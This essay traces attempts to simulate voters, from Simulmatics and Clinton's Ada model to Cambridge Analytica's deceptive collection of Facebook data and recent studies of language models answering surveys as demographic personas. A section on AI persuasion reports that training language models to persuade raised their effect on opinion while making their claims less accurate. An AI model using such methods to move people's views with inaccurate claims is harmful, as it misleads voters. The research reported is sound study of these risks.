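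One study was supposed to find out how village television sets affected people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. The researchers wrote long questionnaires in English and hired Vietnamese interpreters to put them to villagers. The interpreters found that the questions made little sense in translation, and nobody had told them what the study was for. An assessment of the research concluded that the company could not answer its own question without investigating every aspect of Vietnamese life. Lepore writes that the work looked like "a way to study nothing at all" to some people at ARPA.

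Most of the troubles Deitchman lists were administrative. Auditors objected to the style and cost of the company's villa in Saigon. Spending on each task departed from the agreed sums. ARPA had expected eminent professors to spend months in the country, but many planned short visits and left the fieldwork to junior colleagues whom the agency did not know. One professor wanted his wife and son on his research team, and the request went to the Pentagon's director of research, who approved only the wife. Researchers wanted to follow leads as they arose, while the officers responsible for their safety wanted to know in advance whom they would meet and why. Some trips needed a military escort, which is unlikely to have encouraged villagers to speak freely.

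Deitchman credits the company with "one or two reports of unquestioned substance and value". The rest of its work was scientifically disputed, had strayed from the agreed programme, was unfinished when the money ran out, or was challenged by officials who saw no use in it. ARPA ended the contract, in 1967 according to The New Republic, which also mentions allegations of negligence and even fraud. Deitchman says the managers were not dishonest. He also lists the Tet Offensive of early 1968 among the events that interrupted travel, so some of the work may have continued after 1967.

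Deitchman concludes that the experiment failed "largely for bureaucratic reasons". He knew the contract at first hand, but he had also helped to award it, and a clash of office cultures is easier to admit than a poor choice of contractor. Bureaucracy does not explain why the interpreters could not understand the questionnaire. The episode is weak evidence against simulated populations because it involved hardly any simulation. It does show that a reputation from one election could win a company work for which it had neither the data nor the language skills.

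ARPA turned down some ideas that went further. One was a computer system that would hold extensive personal data on everyone in Vietnam, to help the government collect taxes and identify the Viet Cong. Deitchman and his colleagues answered that Americans would never accept such a system at home. They also expected that corrupt officials would abuse it and that people missing from the records would suffer.

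At home, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) protested against the company and Pool personally. In 1969 they also protested against Project Cambridge, an ARPA-funded programme at MIT to develop computer tools for storing and analysing social science data. Its defenders described the tools as general-purpose, while the protesters expected its funder to use them for counterinsurgency. People within the company were also divided over the war. Lepore says most of the scientists who had helped to found it refused to go to Vietnam.

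### A riot at eleven o'clock

The riots in American cities gave the company a last market. President Johnson had appointed the Kerner Commission to find the causes of the riots, and Simulmatics supplied it with information on how the media had responded. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a former government official and Pool's neighbour, joined as a consultant and obtained a contract for the company to forecast riots in Rochester, New York.

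Riot forecasters had much less data than election forecasters, since a city might have had one riot, or none. Even so, the Rochester project produced what the company called "an unqualified prediction of violence", for about 11 p.m. on Sunday 23 July 1967. It is unclear whether any riot took place. Simulmatics insisted that one had, and that police presence had defused it.

That defence made the company's forecasts almost impossible to disprove, because it could count violence as a correct forecast and credit a quiet night to police who had acted on the warning. One correct forecast would have meant little anyway in a summer when dozens of cities had riots. A fair test would have needed many forecasts, for quiet nights and quiet cities as well as tense ones, with some kept from the police until afterwards. Without such a test, which a city might reasonably refuse to run, nobody could say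 that the machine worked.

Even a reliable riot forecast would only have helped the police decide when to turn out, without explaining why people were angry. The Kerner Commission attributed the anger to discrimination in housing, unequal schools and jobs, and obstacles to voting. It called for programmes on an unprecedented scale, which Johnson did not fund.

Simulmatics went bankrupt in 1970. The Computer History Museum says that defence contracts had brought in money in most years, so the company lost its most important customer when the Vietnam work ended.

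### Two histories of the failure

Lepore treats Simulmatics as an early form of today's data industry. The historian Kramer, reviewing her book in *History Does Not Compute*, quotes her description of the company as "the missing link in the history of technology". Lepore attributes its commercial failure to having too little data for most of its projects and to computers that were too slow and too expensive. In the Data & Society interview, she says that "everything the company did badly has since been done well".

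Data looks like the more serious of these shortages. Preparing the punch cards for the 1960 model took a very long time, but the program could then answer a query in about 40 minutes, which is quick enough for most campaigns. A faster computer would not have solved the data problems, such as BBDO's unwillingness to hand over its records or the use of an English questionnaire in a Vietnamese village.

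Lepore thinks that more data and computing power have made the problem worse, since the political objection grows as the machine improves. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, asked in a question sent in for the interview how industry could build systems that support democracy. Lepore answered that the question assumed better code was the remedy, when many critics do not want the program at all. She thinks repairing democracy is a job for the people and those they elect, not for the unelected heads of technology companies.

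Her book's second argument, that human behaviour does not follow laws as falling bodies do, fits badly with the first. She accepts prediction in medicine, astronomy and public health, but not in the study of "the human condition". If people are unpredictable in principle, it is hard to see how companies today could be doing well what Simulmatics did badly. The two claims are compatible if "well" means profitably, because an advertiser who reaches millions of people can make money from guesses only slightly better than chance. But the second argument is too strong as a general claim about behaviour, since the religion simulation of August 1960 captured much of the variation among the Northern states before anyone had voted. Her democratic objection is stronger because it does not depend on the predictions being wrong.

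McKelvey gives Simulmatics a much smaller part, saying it gets only a footnote. His *SimPolitics* runs from the 1960s to the late 1980s and, according to Penguin Random House, covers attempts to win campaigns, predict coups and forecast the future by simulation. The computers that changed campaigning were those used to keep databases and address direct mail, which was remarkable at the time, though it sounds routine now.

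This is partly because the 480 voter types had no names or addresses, so a campaign could not write to them. If a campaign's mailing list shows that a woman gave ten dollars after a letter about taxes, it can write to her about taxes again, see whether she replies, and update the list. Each mailing tests what the campaign learned from the last one against what real people do, so nobody has to simulate her. She also receives an appeal that her neighbours may never see, which is close to what Burdick feared, though mailing lists did much more to bring this about than the simulator that alarmed him.

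McKelvey is more convincing about causation. Kramer traces the influence of Simulmatics on Silicon Valley through Pool's later books on communications technology, not through the voter model or its data. The writer Stewart Brand championed those books, and they became key texts for a libertarian think tank in the 1990s. Facebook resembles Simulmatics in some ways, but it could have turned out much the same if Greenfield had never founded the company.

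McKelvey's history, like Lepore's, does not support the hope that better technology will fix the problems, though for a different reason. People have been announcing a computer revolution in politics for more than sixty years, so a more powerful machine is as likely to revive the old promises as to fulfil them. Even a much better simulator could be less useful to a campaign than a record of who answered its last letter.

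## Two campaign models of 2016: Clinton's Ada and Cambridge Analytica

Unlike Simulmatics, American campaigns by 2016 had a file that listed almost every voter by name and address and showed which elections each had voted in. Two ventures in that year's presidential race used such files. Hillary Clinton's staff used a program called Ada to simulate the election and help decide where to spend money, but the forecast they relied on turned out wrong. Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump, sold predictions of individual voters' personalities. It got much of its data by deceiving people, and made claims about that data that nobody has been able to confirm.

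### What went into Ada

The public first heard of Ada just after Clinton lost, when John Wagner of The Washington Post described it. Ada, which the staff had named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, ran 400,000 simulations of the race a day. Fortune (2016) repeats Wagner's description of the input as "a raft of polling numbers, public and private". The campaign added voter data it had collected itself and, once early voting began, the early returns.

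Stanley Greenberg, Bill Clinton's pollster in 1992, describes the wider analytics of Hillary Clinton's campaign in *Shattered* (2017), his review in The American Prospect of a book about the campaign. The models drew on a database of 200 million voters, with their turnout histories and demographic and consumer information. The campaign updated the projections every day with a brief automated poll.

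Ada's code is not public, but election simulations generally work in the same way. The program takes an estimated margin for each state, adds a random error about as large as polls usually make, and records who wins it. It then adds up the electoral votes. After many runs, the operator can count how often each state decided the election. If Pennsylvania is decisive in 20 per cent of runs and Wisconsin in 3 per cent, an advertisement in Pennsylvania looks like the better buy. According to Wagner, Ada's reports showed which states were most likely to decide the election, and guided where Clinton travelled and advertised.

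The Week's *Hillary Clinton's 'invisible guiding hand' used to work for Bill O'Reilly*, citing Politico, reports that data from Elan Kriegel, the Clinton campaign's director of analytics, had determined how the campaign spent $60 million on television. A polemical essay, Oxford University Press' *How Trump beat Ada's big data* (2018), makes the stronger claim that Ada determined "virtually every dollar" of the television budget, but it names no source for this.

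Only a few senior aides could use Ada, which ran on its own server as a precaution against hackers. Roff, Winterton and Bliss of Arizona State University argue that restricting access also protected its results from criticism. Greenberg similarly complains that the campaign manager, Robby Mook, did not share his analytics with other staff, although campaigns normally circulate polls among senior people at once. An organiser in Detroit who thought the Michigan figure looked wrong had no way to see how the campaign had reached it.

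### Michigan and Wisconsin

The campaign's neglect of Michigan and Wisconsin is well documented. Cook's December 2016 column, *How Analytical Models Failed Clinton*, reports that the campaign ran no television advertisements of its own in Wisconsin until the last week of October and made no concerted effort in Michigan until a week before the vote. It spent more on Arizona, Georgia and the Omaha market than on Michigan and Wisconsin combined, though a national purchase of $70 million also reached viewers in both states. Politico, cited in Outside the Beltway's *Why Did Clinton Lose The Election?*, reported that when a service workers' union tried to send volunteers to Michigan from Iowa, which looked lost, Clinton's headquarters ordered them back to Iowa as a decoy to mislead Trump. Politico also reported that the campaign's models still had her winning Michigan by 5 points on election morning.

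Ada's role is harder to establish. Wagner wrote that the importance of Michigan and Wisconsin apparently never became clear, or became clear too late, while aides told him that Ada had identified Pennsylvania as crucial early on. This is consistent with Ada ranking the two states too low, but no published record includes its rankings. People also decided how much to trust Ada. The analytics team had got the Michigan primary badly wrong in March, which Mook attributed to unexpectedly high turnout.

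Some decisions blamed on data had little to do with simulated elections. An organiser in the Midwest told HuffPost that headquarters forbade canvassers to leave leaflets on doors because the statistics showed that leaflets did not persuade voters. Headquarters may have read the research correctly.

The neglect was probably not why Clinton lost the presidency. She and her allies spent $42 million on television in Pennsylvania and lost the state by about the same margin as Wisconsin. Winning Michigan and Wisconsin without Pennsylvania would have given her 258 electoral votes, 12 short of a majority. FiveThirtyEight (2017) points out that she also spent plenty of time in Iowa, which she lost heavily, and considers her image and message more important than her travel schedule.

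### 400,000 runs with the same mistake

Both Greenberg and Cook blame the campaign for stopping state polling near the end. Cook writes that tracking polls "would have certainly caught" the slippage in Michigan and Wisconsin, but his own figures make that doubtful. Clinton led in all 32 public polls of Wisconsin from mid-August on, including by 6 points in the last one from Marquette University, the state's most respected pollster, but she lost the state by 0.8 points. In Michigan she led the polling average by 3.6 points and lost by 0.2.

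These polls were wrong in the same direction for shared reasons. AAPOR's review of the 2016 polls found that many state polls had interviewed too many college graduates, who favoured Clinton, without correcting for it. Voters who decided late also went heavily for Trump. Clinton's director of opinion research, Navin Nayak, told supporters after the election that the campaign had expected people who disliked both candidates to split evenly. Instead, they favoured Trump by 20 to 30 points.

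An invented example shows why more simulations could not have helped. Suppose the polls put a candidate 4 points ahead in a state, and the program adds a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. She wins about 84 per cent of the runs. With 100 runs, that figure has a standard error of nearly 4 points; with 400,000 runs, it is less than a tenth of a point. Now suppose the polls reached too many graduates and the race is actually tied. Her true chance is 50 per cent, but the program still gives about 84 per cent however many times it runs, because every run starts from the same false lead.

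A lead can also look safer than it is if the program ignores polling errors that states share. Suppose Clinton needs to win only one of three states and has a 16 percent chance of losing each. If the program draws a separate error for each state, she loses all three in 0.16 × 0.16 × 0.16 of the runs, or about 1 in 250. If the polls in all three states have the same error, she loses all three in about 1 run in 6.

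A modeller can allow for this by simulating errors that similar states share. FiveThirtyEight did so, treating results in the Midwest as highly correlated, and gave Trump nearly three chances in ten when most other forecasters gave him far less. Its polls were no better than anyone else's, but it allowed more for their possible error. It is unclear from public accounts whether Ada did the same. The mistake was common. In a forecasting contest that DrivenData ran, the entries as a group underestimated Trump, which the organisers attributed to relying too much on polls.

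One Clinton official asked HuffPost what the campaign should have done differently when both its own polls and public polls showed her winning. It could have looked for evidence that did not depend on those polls. Cook recalls that two members of Congress from Michigan, one from each party, warned him for months that the state was closer than people thought.

### From a Facebook "like" to an advertisement

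Clinton's campaign also used its models to choose messages. It concluded, for example, that white working-class men with daughters responded better to messages about Trump's remarks on women than to a plain economic message. Cambridge Analytica offered to match messages to each voter's personality.

The idea came from the University of Cambridge. Researchers there had found that the public pages a person "liked" on Facebook could predict scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, five traits that psychologists abbreviate as OCEAN. Liking the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days*, George W. Bush and hip-hop, for instance, went with a conservative and conventional personality. In June 2014 Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate, SCL Elections, signed a contract with a company owned by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge. Phillips, in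 *Opinion of the Commission*, the ruling of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sets out what happened next:

1. A survey firm paid Americans a few dollars each to answer a questionnaire and let Kogan's app read their Facebook profiles. Between 250,000 and 270,000 agreed.
2. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect the likes of those users' friends, another 50 to 65 million people who had never used it.
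3. Kogan trained an algorithm on the people who had done both, so that it could predict a personality from likes alone, and applied it to the friends.
4. The partners matched the profiles to voter records. About 30 million registered voters ended up with a set of predicted scores.

In the last step, a campaign would group voters with similar scores and write an advertisement for each group. Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, demonstrated this at a New York conference in September 2016, using the right to own guns as his example. An anxious, conscientious voter would see a burglar's hand breaking a window, while an agreeable traditionalist would see a father and son out shooting at sunset. Nix said the company could predict the personality of every adult in the United States.

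The predictions were cruder than this implied. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, reported a correlation of about 0.56 between scores predicted from likes and people's own questionnaire scores, which leaves more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Their model needed about 300 likes to judge a person as well as a spouse, but only about 10 to match a colleague. Kogan generally treated a score as reliable if it was based on at least 10 likes.

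### What the regulators found

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, seized the company's servers and tried to reconstruct its methods. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that most of the company's data science relied on free, widely used software libraries, and that it found no sign of proprietary technology. The models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but their accuracy on anyone else "was likely much lower". Internal messages showed that staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their leaders were saying in public.

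The company's marketing promised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO thought might be an exaggeration. The ICO's partial list of the data the company held in September 2015 supports that view. The most detailed file had 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people, and another had about 500 on each of 160 million. A voter in every listed file would have had only about 4,150 data points, and no more than 30 million people could have been in all of them.

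The investigators could not determine whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data, but they suspected that some of it had played a part in the 2016 presidential race. MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds* notes that Cruz's and Trump's campaigns both used Cambridge Analytica to target voters, though the company had denied using the Facebook data for Trump. The ICO ruled out the data's use in the Brexit referendum because the data Kogan had handed over was about American voters.

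The ICO's account has limits. Some of the seized devices were damaged or encrypted, and several senior people refused interviews. A former member of the parliamentary committee that had questioned the commissioner argued in Byline Times (2020) that her letter was narrow and left out newer evidence that Trump's campaign had tried to deter Black Americans from voting.

The FTC's case was about deception. When half of the survey participants refused to let the app read their profiles, the partners added a promise that it would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The app still collected each user's Facebook ID, which can be used to find their name. Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, never answered the complaint, so the commission treated the facts as undisputed and held no trial. It ordered the company to delete the data and everything built from it (FTC, 2019).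 Facebook paid $5 billion in a related case. The FTC did not rule on whether the advertisements had worked.

### Do tailored messages persuade better?

A fair test of personalized messages compares them with one good message for everybody. Language models have made such tests much easier, since they can write a new message for each participant. The largest such study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Giving a model personal information about the person it was talking to increased the change in opinion by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade mattered much more, raising its effect by up to 51 per cent, and the most persuasive combination of methods moved opinion by about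 16 points.

Lisa Argyle and colleagues reached a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). In two experiments, they showed people AI-written arguments against their own views, either generic or customised to each person's traits and beliefs. Both kinds changed attitudes, but the customised ones were not clearly more persuasive.

The best recent evidence for tailoring is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues. Nine hundred Americans debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's age, sex, education, politics and similar details. With these details, GPT-4 had 81 per cent higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement. Without them, its advantage was smaller and may have been due to chance. Because the 81 per cent figure compares tailored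 GPT-4 arguments with a human opponent's, it does not measure how much tailoring contributed. The much larger British study measured this directly and found that tailoring added little.

Earlier experiments mostly point the same way. Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages for 8,587 people on four issues. The tailored messages moved support by 4.8 points and the general ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) had more success by testing many advertisements in advance and using an algorithm to choose one for each person. In one study, this beat the alternatives, including the single best advertisement, by at least 70 per cent. But the gain appeared mainly on one of two issues, and matching on more than one trait added nothing detectable.

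The study that Cambridge Analytica's critics and admirers cited most, published by Sandra Matz and colleagues in 2017, was about shopping. It reported up to 50 per cent more purchases when Facebook advertisements matched people's personalities. In the cosmetics trial behind that figure, more than 3 million people saw the advertisements and 390 bought something. The trial compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones, which are easier to beat than a good general advertisement. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's system chose which users saw each version, so the groups may have differed from the start.

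Tailoring may add little because people respond to the same advertisement in much the same way. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 political advertisements, most from the 2016 presidential race, on 34,000 people. The average effect on vote choice was less than one percentage point, and it varied little with the viewer's party or home state.

Errors in prediction shrink the gain further. Suppose a message matched to a voter's personality gains 2 points over a general one when the prediction is right and loses 2 points when it is wrong. A company that classifies 65 per cent of voters correctly would gain 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 2, or 0.6 points, on average. The experiments with language models mostly used what participants had said about themselves, so they gave tailoring a better chance of working than Cambridge Analytica's predicted scores would have.

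A small effect could still matter in a close election. Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by no more than 0.8 points each, so a swing of about 0.4 points from him to Clinton in all three would have changed the result. But crediting Cambridge Analytica with a shift of that size would require evidence of who saw its advertisements and how they would have voted otherwise, and nobody has produced it.

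### Harm without persuasion

Taking the data was wrong even if none of the advertisements worked. The app's users agreed because of a false promise, and their friends never had the chance to refuse. The harm to them was complete once the company had their profiles, so the FTC could order the data deleted without asking whether a personality score had ever changed a vote.

Manipulation is a different charge and needs more proof. It requires evidence that the predictions were good enough to use, that a campaign used them, and that the messages changed what people did. For Cambridge Analytica, the evidence is weak on the first point, incomplete on the second and missing on the third. Burdick's objection to dividing the electorate into separate audiences applies even if the messages fail to persuade.

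Consent also gives little protection against persuasion. A company could pay honestly for every profile and still mislead voters, or mislead them without using profiles. In the 2025 British study, the methods that made language models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, and these methods required no information about the listener.

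## Language models answering as demographic groups

Cambridge Analytica guessed voters' traits so that campaigns could decide what to say to them. In silicon sampling, the researcher already knows people's traits, usually from an academic survey with the names removed, and uses a language model to guess their opinions.

The researcher describes one respondent at a time, as Morris did, and asks the model questions from the survey that respondent answered. After a few thousand rounds, the researcher can compare the model's answers with the respondents' own.

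The prompts look much like the one Morris printed. In one prompt, for example, *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* told GPT-4 that it was a male Hispanic Roman Catholic with a graduate degree, answering a survey in 2020. The prompt then gave a question on abortion from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, with five numbered answers to choose from.

A language model answers a multiple-choice question by assigning a probability to each option and then picking one, usually with some randomness. If 60 per cent of the real people who fit a description chose option 4, a good model would give that option a probability of about 0.6 and choose it about sixty times in a hundred runs. The method depends on this match because a simulated population must include minority answers as well as the most common one.

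### GPT-3 and the presidential vote

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2023), using GPT-3, a model from 2020. They accepted that text from the internet does not represent the public. But they argued that a model trained on it holds the opinions of many different groups, and that the right description can bring out the right ones. They called a model's success at this its "algorithmic fidelity" and proposed four criteria:

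- Readers cannot tell the model's text from text that people wrote.
- Readers can work out from the text what sort of person the description was about.
- The text follows naturally from the description in form, tone and content.
- The answers are related to one another, and to people's traits, as they are in real surveys.

They set no numerical thresholds, so it is hard to say when a model fails.

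For the first criterion, GPT-3 and real Americans each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought people had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's.

The best-known result is about voting. GPT-3 received descriptions of ANES respondents and completed a sentence saying whom they had voted for.

| Election | Republican share, ANES respondents | Republican share, GPT-3 | Error in points |
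|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | −1.3 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | −4.5 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | +6.0 |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the 2020 row is an out-of-sample test. That row has the largest error, though GPT-3's estimate still had Trump behind. GPT-3's answers closely matched individual votes in all three years, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 on a measure designed for two-way choices.

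This was easier than it sounds because the descriptions included each person's party and position between liberal and conservative. A conservative Republican's vote, for example, is easy to guess. The match was poor for independents who leaned toward neither party, where that clue is missing, although political scientists also find those voters hard to predict.

GPT-3 also had a lot of help in the test of the fourth criterion, because it received a respondent's real answers to eleven questions and had to predict only the twelfth. The links between the real answers and the predicted one were almost as strong as in the survey, with an impressively small average difference of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most later researchers have given the model little beyond a person's traits and taken all the opinions from the model, and their results look very different.

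### Good averages, too little spread

James Bisbee and colleagues ran a larger test with ChatGPT in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). They described 7,530 ANES respondents, generated thirty simulated people for each, and asked the simulated people to rate from 0 to 100 how warmly they felt towards sixteen groups, such as Muslims, immigrants and the two parties.

Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real average, which is a lenient standard because a standard deviation on this scale is roughly 20 points. Splitting the respondents by party exposed errors of 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats, for example, liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did.

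The simulated answers also varied too little, which can mislead anyone who uses them to plan a survey. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a rise since 2012 in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one. ChatGPT's answers overstated the rise and had about half the real spread. A researcher who relied on them would calculate that 33 interviews were almost certain to give a clear result, when about 300 would be needed.

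Bisbee and colleagues then ran regressions, which estimate how feelings vary with one trait, such as age, when the others stay the same. Of the coefficients based on ChatGPT's answers, 48 per cent differed significantly from those based on real answers. Of those that differed, 32 per cent, or about 15 per cent of all the coefficients, had the wrong sign. A researcher relying on ChatGPT might have reported that older people felt warmer towards a group when they actually felt cooler.

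The same prompt also gave different results in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model.

### What newer models changed

Newer models write much better than GPT-3, but their estimates of public opinion have not improved as much. Shor, Kennedy and Austin's unfinished draft *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026) compared about thirty models, most of them small or inexpensive, with 17,673 Americans who answered 30 policy questions in 2021. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, missing the true level of support by 8 points on average. GPT-3.5 missed by 10 points and the later GPT-5 mini by 14. Errors were larger within parties, with a median error for Republicans of 19 to 34 points, depending on the model.

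Newer models also make people's opinions too consistent. Political scientists use the word "constraint" for how well a person's view on one issue predicts their view on another. In 1964 Philip Converse argued that constraint is weak in most people and strong mainly in those who follow politics closely. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. Constraint was substantially higher in the models than in the respondents, and demographic traits accounted for much more of it.

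In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) compared three models' answers with people's answers on three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as closely correlated in the models' answers as in people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's.

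GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest and strongest of the three models, had the most extreme result. Its simulated Democrats and Republicans varied within their own parties only 41 per cent as much as real ones. But the researchers tested it on just one survey, and it answered all fourteen questions at once, while the other two models answered them separately. Having its earlier answers in context may have made its later ones more consistent. The result does not show that stronger models are worse at reproducing this variation, but it is no evidence that a stronger model alone will fix the problem.

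Two simple remedies are to make the answers more random and to tell the model that real people hold mixed views. Both loosen the links between opinions, but the simulated people then change their answers too easily. When researchers questioned real respondents again ten days later, most gave the same answers. Under these remedies, one model's answers were only 33 to 59 per cent as stable as those of the real respondents. Bang and colleagues did better by giving each simulated person a few fixed departures from their party's positions, but they also had to adjust the totals to match real survey results.

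Language models make similar errors outside politics. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, asked three models about musical taste, using descriptions of 9,249 Americans from a 2012 survey. They generated sixty simulated respondents for each real one, 554,940 in all. Real respondents liked about 24 per cent of the 17 genres, while simulated respondents liked 40 to 46 per cent. Gospel appealed to 26 per cent of real respondents and 86 per cent of those simulated by GPT-4.1.

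On average, the simulated links between tastes were about as strong as those in the real survey, but they connected the wrong tastes. Real people who like blues often like classic rock too, and the models almost lost this link. They also created a strong link between hip-hop and bluegrass, which real listeners barely show. (The statistic doesn't show direction, so simulated hip-hop fans may have been unusually likely or unusually unlikely to enjoy bluegrass.) Ma and colleagues found that the models also exaggerated stereotypes. Women are about 11 points more likely than men to enjoy Broadway musicals, other traits being equal, and the models widened this gap by another 45 points. Real women also like country music slightly more than men do, but this difference nearly disappeared in the simulated answers.

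Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared respondents' sets of answers rather than single questions. For each real respondent, they found the simulated one with the most similar answers to 100 questions. At their main settings, all six language models produced less similar matches than a program that drew each answer separately from the real totals for that question. The program had the advantage of using those totals, but it ignored correlations between answers. With stronger models or more reasoning, some simulations did as well as the program or better, but none did as well as a statistical model that also used the correlations between real answers.

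Simulation would be most useful for groups that pollsters struggle to reach, but the evidence that it works for them is poor. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), Tan and colleagues found that simulation in Singapore was more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Shor and colleagues say that performance deteriorates substantially for rarer groups such as Black Republicans. Their figures for GPT-3.5 only partly support this. The average error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for white Republicans, but the model identified the majority view of Black Republicans on only 15 of the 30 issues, no better than chance, compared with 25 for white Republicans.

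They also gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of the same 200 people a hundred times, changing only the order of the traits. Support for a policy varied by 6 to 20 points between the lowest run and the highest. Some of that variation could be ordinary randomness in the model's answers, which a hundred runs with the traits in one fixed order would measure.

### A 60–40 group that comes back as 95–5

An invented example shows how too little spread affects a result. A town of 1,000 voters is deciding on a new school tax.

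| Group | Voters | Real support | Simulated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 600 | 60% | 95% |
| Other residents | 400 | 30% | 5% |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 48% | 59% |

The model correctly predicts which way each group leans but gets the result wrong. The tax actually loses by 520 votes to 480, but in the simulation it wins by 590 to 410. Exaggerating the parents' support adds 210 votes for the tax, while exaggerating the other residents' opposition removes only 100. Poststratification cannot correct this, because it adjusts only the sizes of the groups, which were already right.

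The simulation also makes the town look far more divided than it is, widening the gap in support between the two groups from 30 points to 90. Group membership explains about 9 per cent of the variation in real votes but 80 per cent in the simulation. Two parents chosen at random would disagree 48 per cent of the time in the real town, but less than 10 per cent of the time in the simulation. The simulation shows only 30 parents opposing the tax when 240 actually do, so a council that relied on it might not think it worth asking what they object to.

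### Why the answers bunch together

One explanation is that models rely on stereotypes. People rarely state their age, race and income when they give an opinion online, so the training data contains few direct examples of what, say, a middle-aged Hispanic Catholic thinks about trade. It probably contains far more text about such groups, and writers tend to mention a group when they think it differs from others.

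Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how much a description of a person determines a model's answers. They described 14,000 respondents from 28 European countries to two models and asked the models 15 questions about attitudes. In real people, the traits in the description explained 19 per cent of the variation in answers. The same traits produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers. The models' answers depended most on whichever trait was closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers removed that trait, the answers usually depended on the next most important one instead.

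There is mixed evidence for a simpler explanation, a shortage of text by minorities. The Singapore result fits this explanation, but in the music study the models matched white, richer and better-educated respondents slightly worse than others.

Another explanation is that training rewards the typical answer. Suppose a model knows that a group splits 60–40 but not which side a particular member is on. If it answers 60–40 at random, it will match that person 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. Answering 95–5 raises this to 59 per cent, and always giving the majority answer raises it to 60. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* gives the general proof. If a share *pᵢ* of the group holds opinion *i* and the model gives that opinion with probability *qᵢ*, the chance of a match is

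Σ *pᵢqᵢ* ≤ *p₁*,

where *p₁* is the share holding the commonest opinion. The model reaches this limit by never giving any other answer.

A model can therefore score higher on individual accuracy by leaving out minority opinions. On the abortion question, GPT-4 had an expected match rate of 49 per cent, weighted by group size. A perfect copy of each group's real split of opinion would have scored 44 per cent.

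The proof shows why a model might learn to give typical answers, but not that it did. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, provide more direct evidence. When they told GPT-4o to choose one option 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, it chose the first in all 200 attempts. On real survey questions, they ran combinations of persona and question fifty times each, and 57 per cent of these combinations produced the same answer every time.

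They traced much of this to instruction tuning, which trains a text predictor to act as an assistant that follows requests. In three model families, the tuned version was worse than the original at producing varied answers. In a fourth, whose developers publish every stage, the problem grew with each stage of tuning. The 2020 version of GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, which may partly explain why Argyle's results look better than many later ones.

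A model could look better than it is if its training text included the survey results, because it may be reproducing them instead of inferring what a group thinks. The 2012 and 2016 surveys, and many articles about them, were online before GPT-3's training ended. Shor and colleagues deliberately used a 2021 survey that all their models could have been trained on. Their tests therefore cannot rule out this problem, but the large errors are more striking because the models may have had this advantage.

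Memorization is unlikely to explain all the successes, though. GPT-3's training data could not have included the 2020 vote, and the sixteen models in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* were worth at least as many human respondents on polls conducted after their training as on older ones. But the zoning question that Morris's best model got badly wrong was also new, so a model that does well on familiar questions still needs testing on unfamiliar ones.

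### When the method works better

Language models can estimate public opinion more accurately without personas. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how the whole population would split on a question, the error was 22 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when they combined the answers of a hundred simulated people. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to move to a different option to match the real ones. An error of 22 per cent is still large, but the result suggests that the model contains more information about public opinion than its answers as simulated people reflect.

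Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, also question the value of personas. Using two freely available models and more than 70,000 answers, they found that adding a description of the respondent did not clearly improve the overall match with real respondents' answers and often made it worse.

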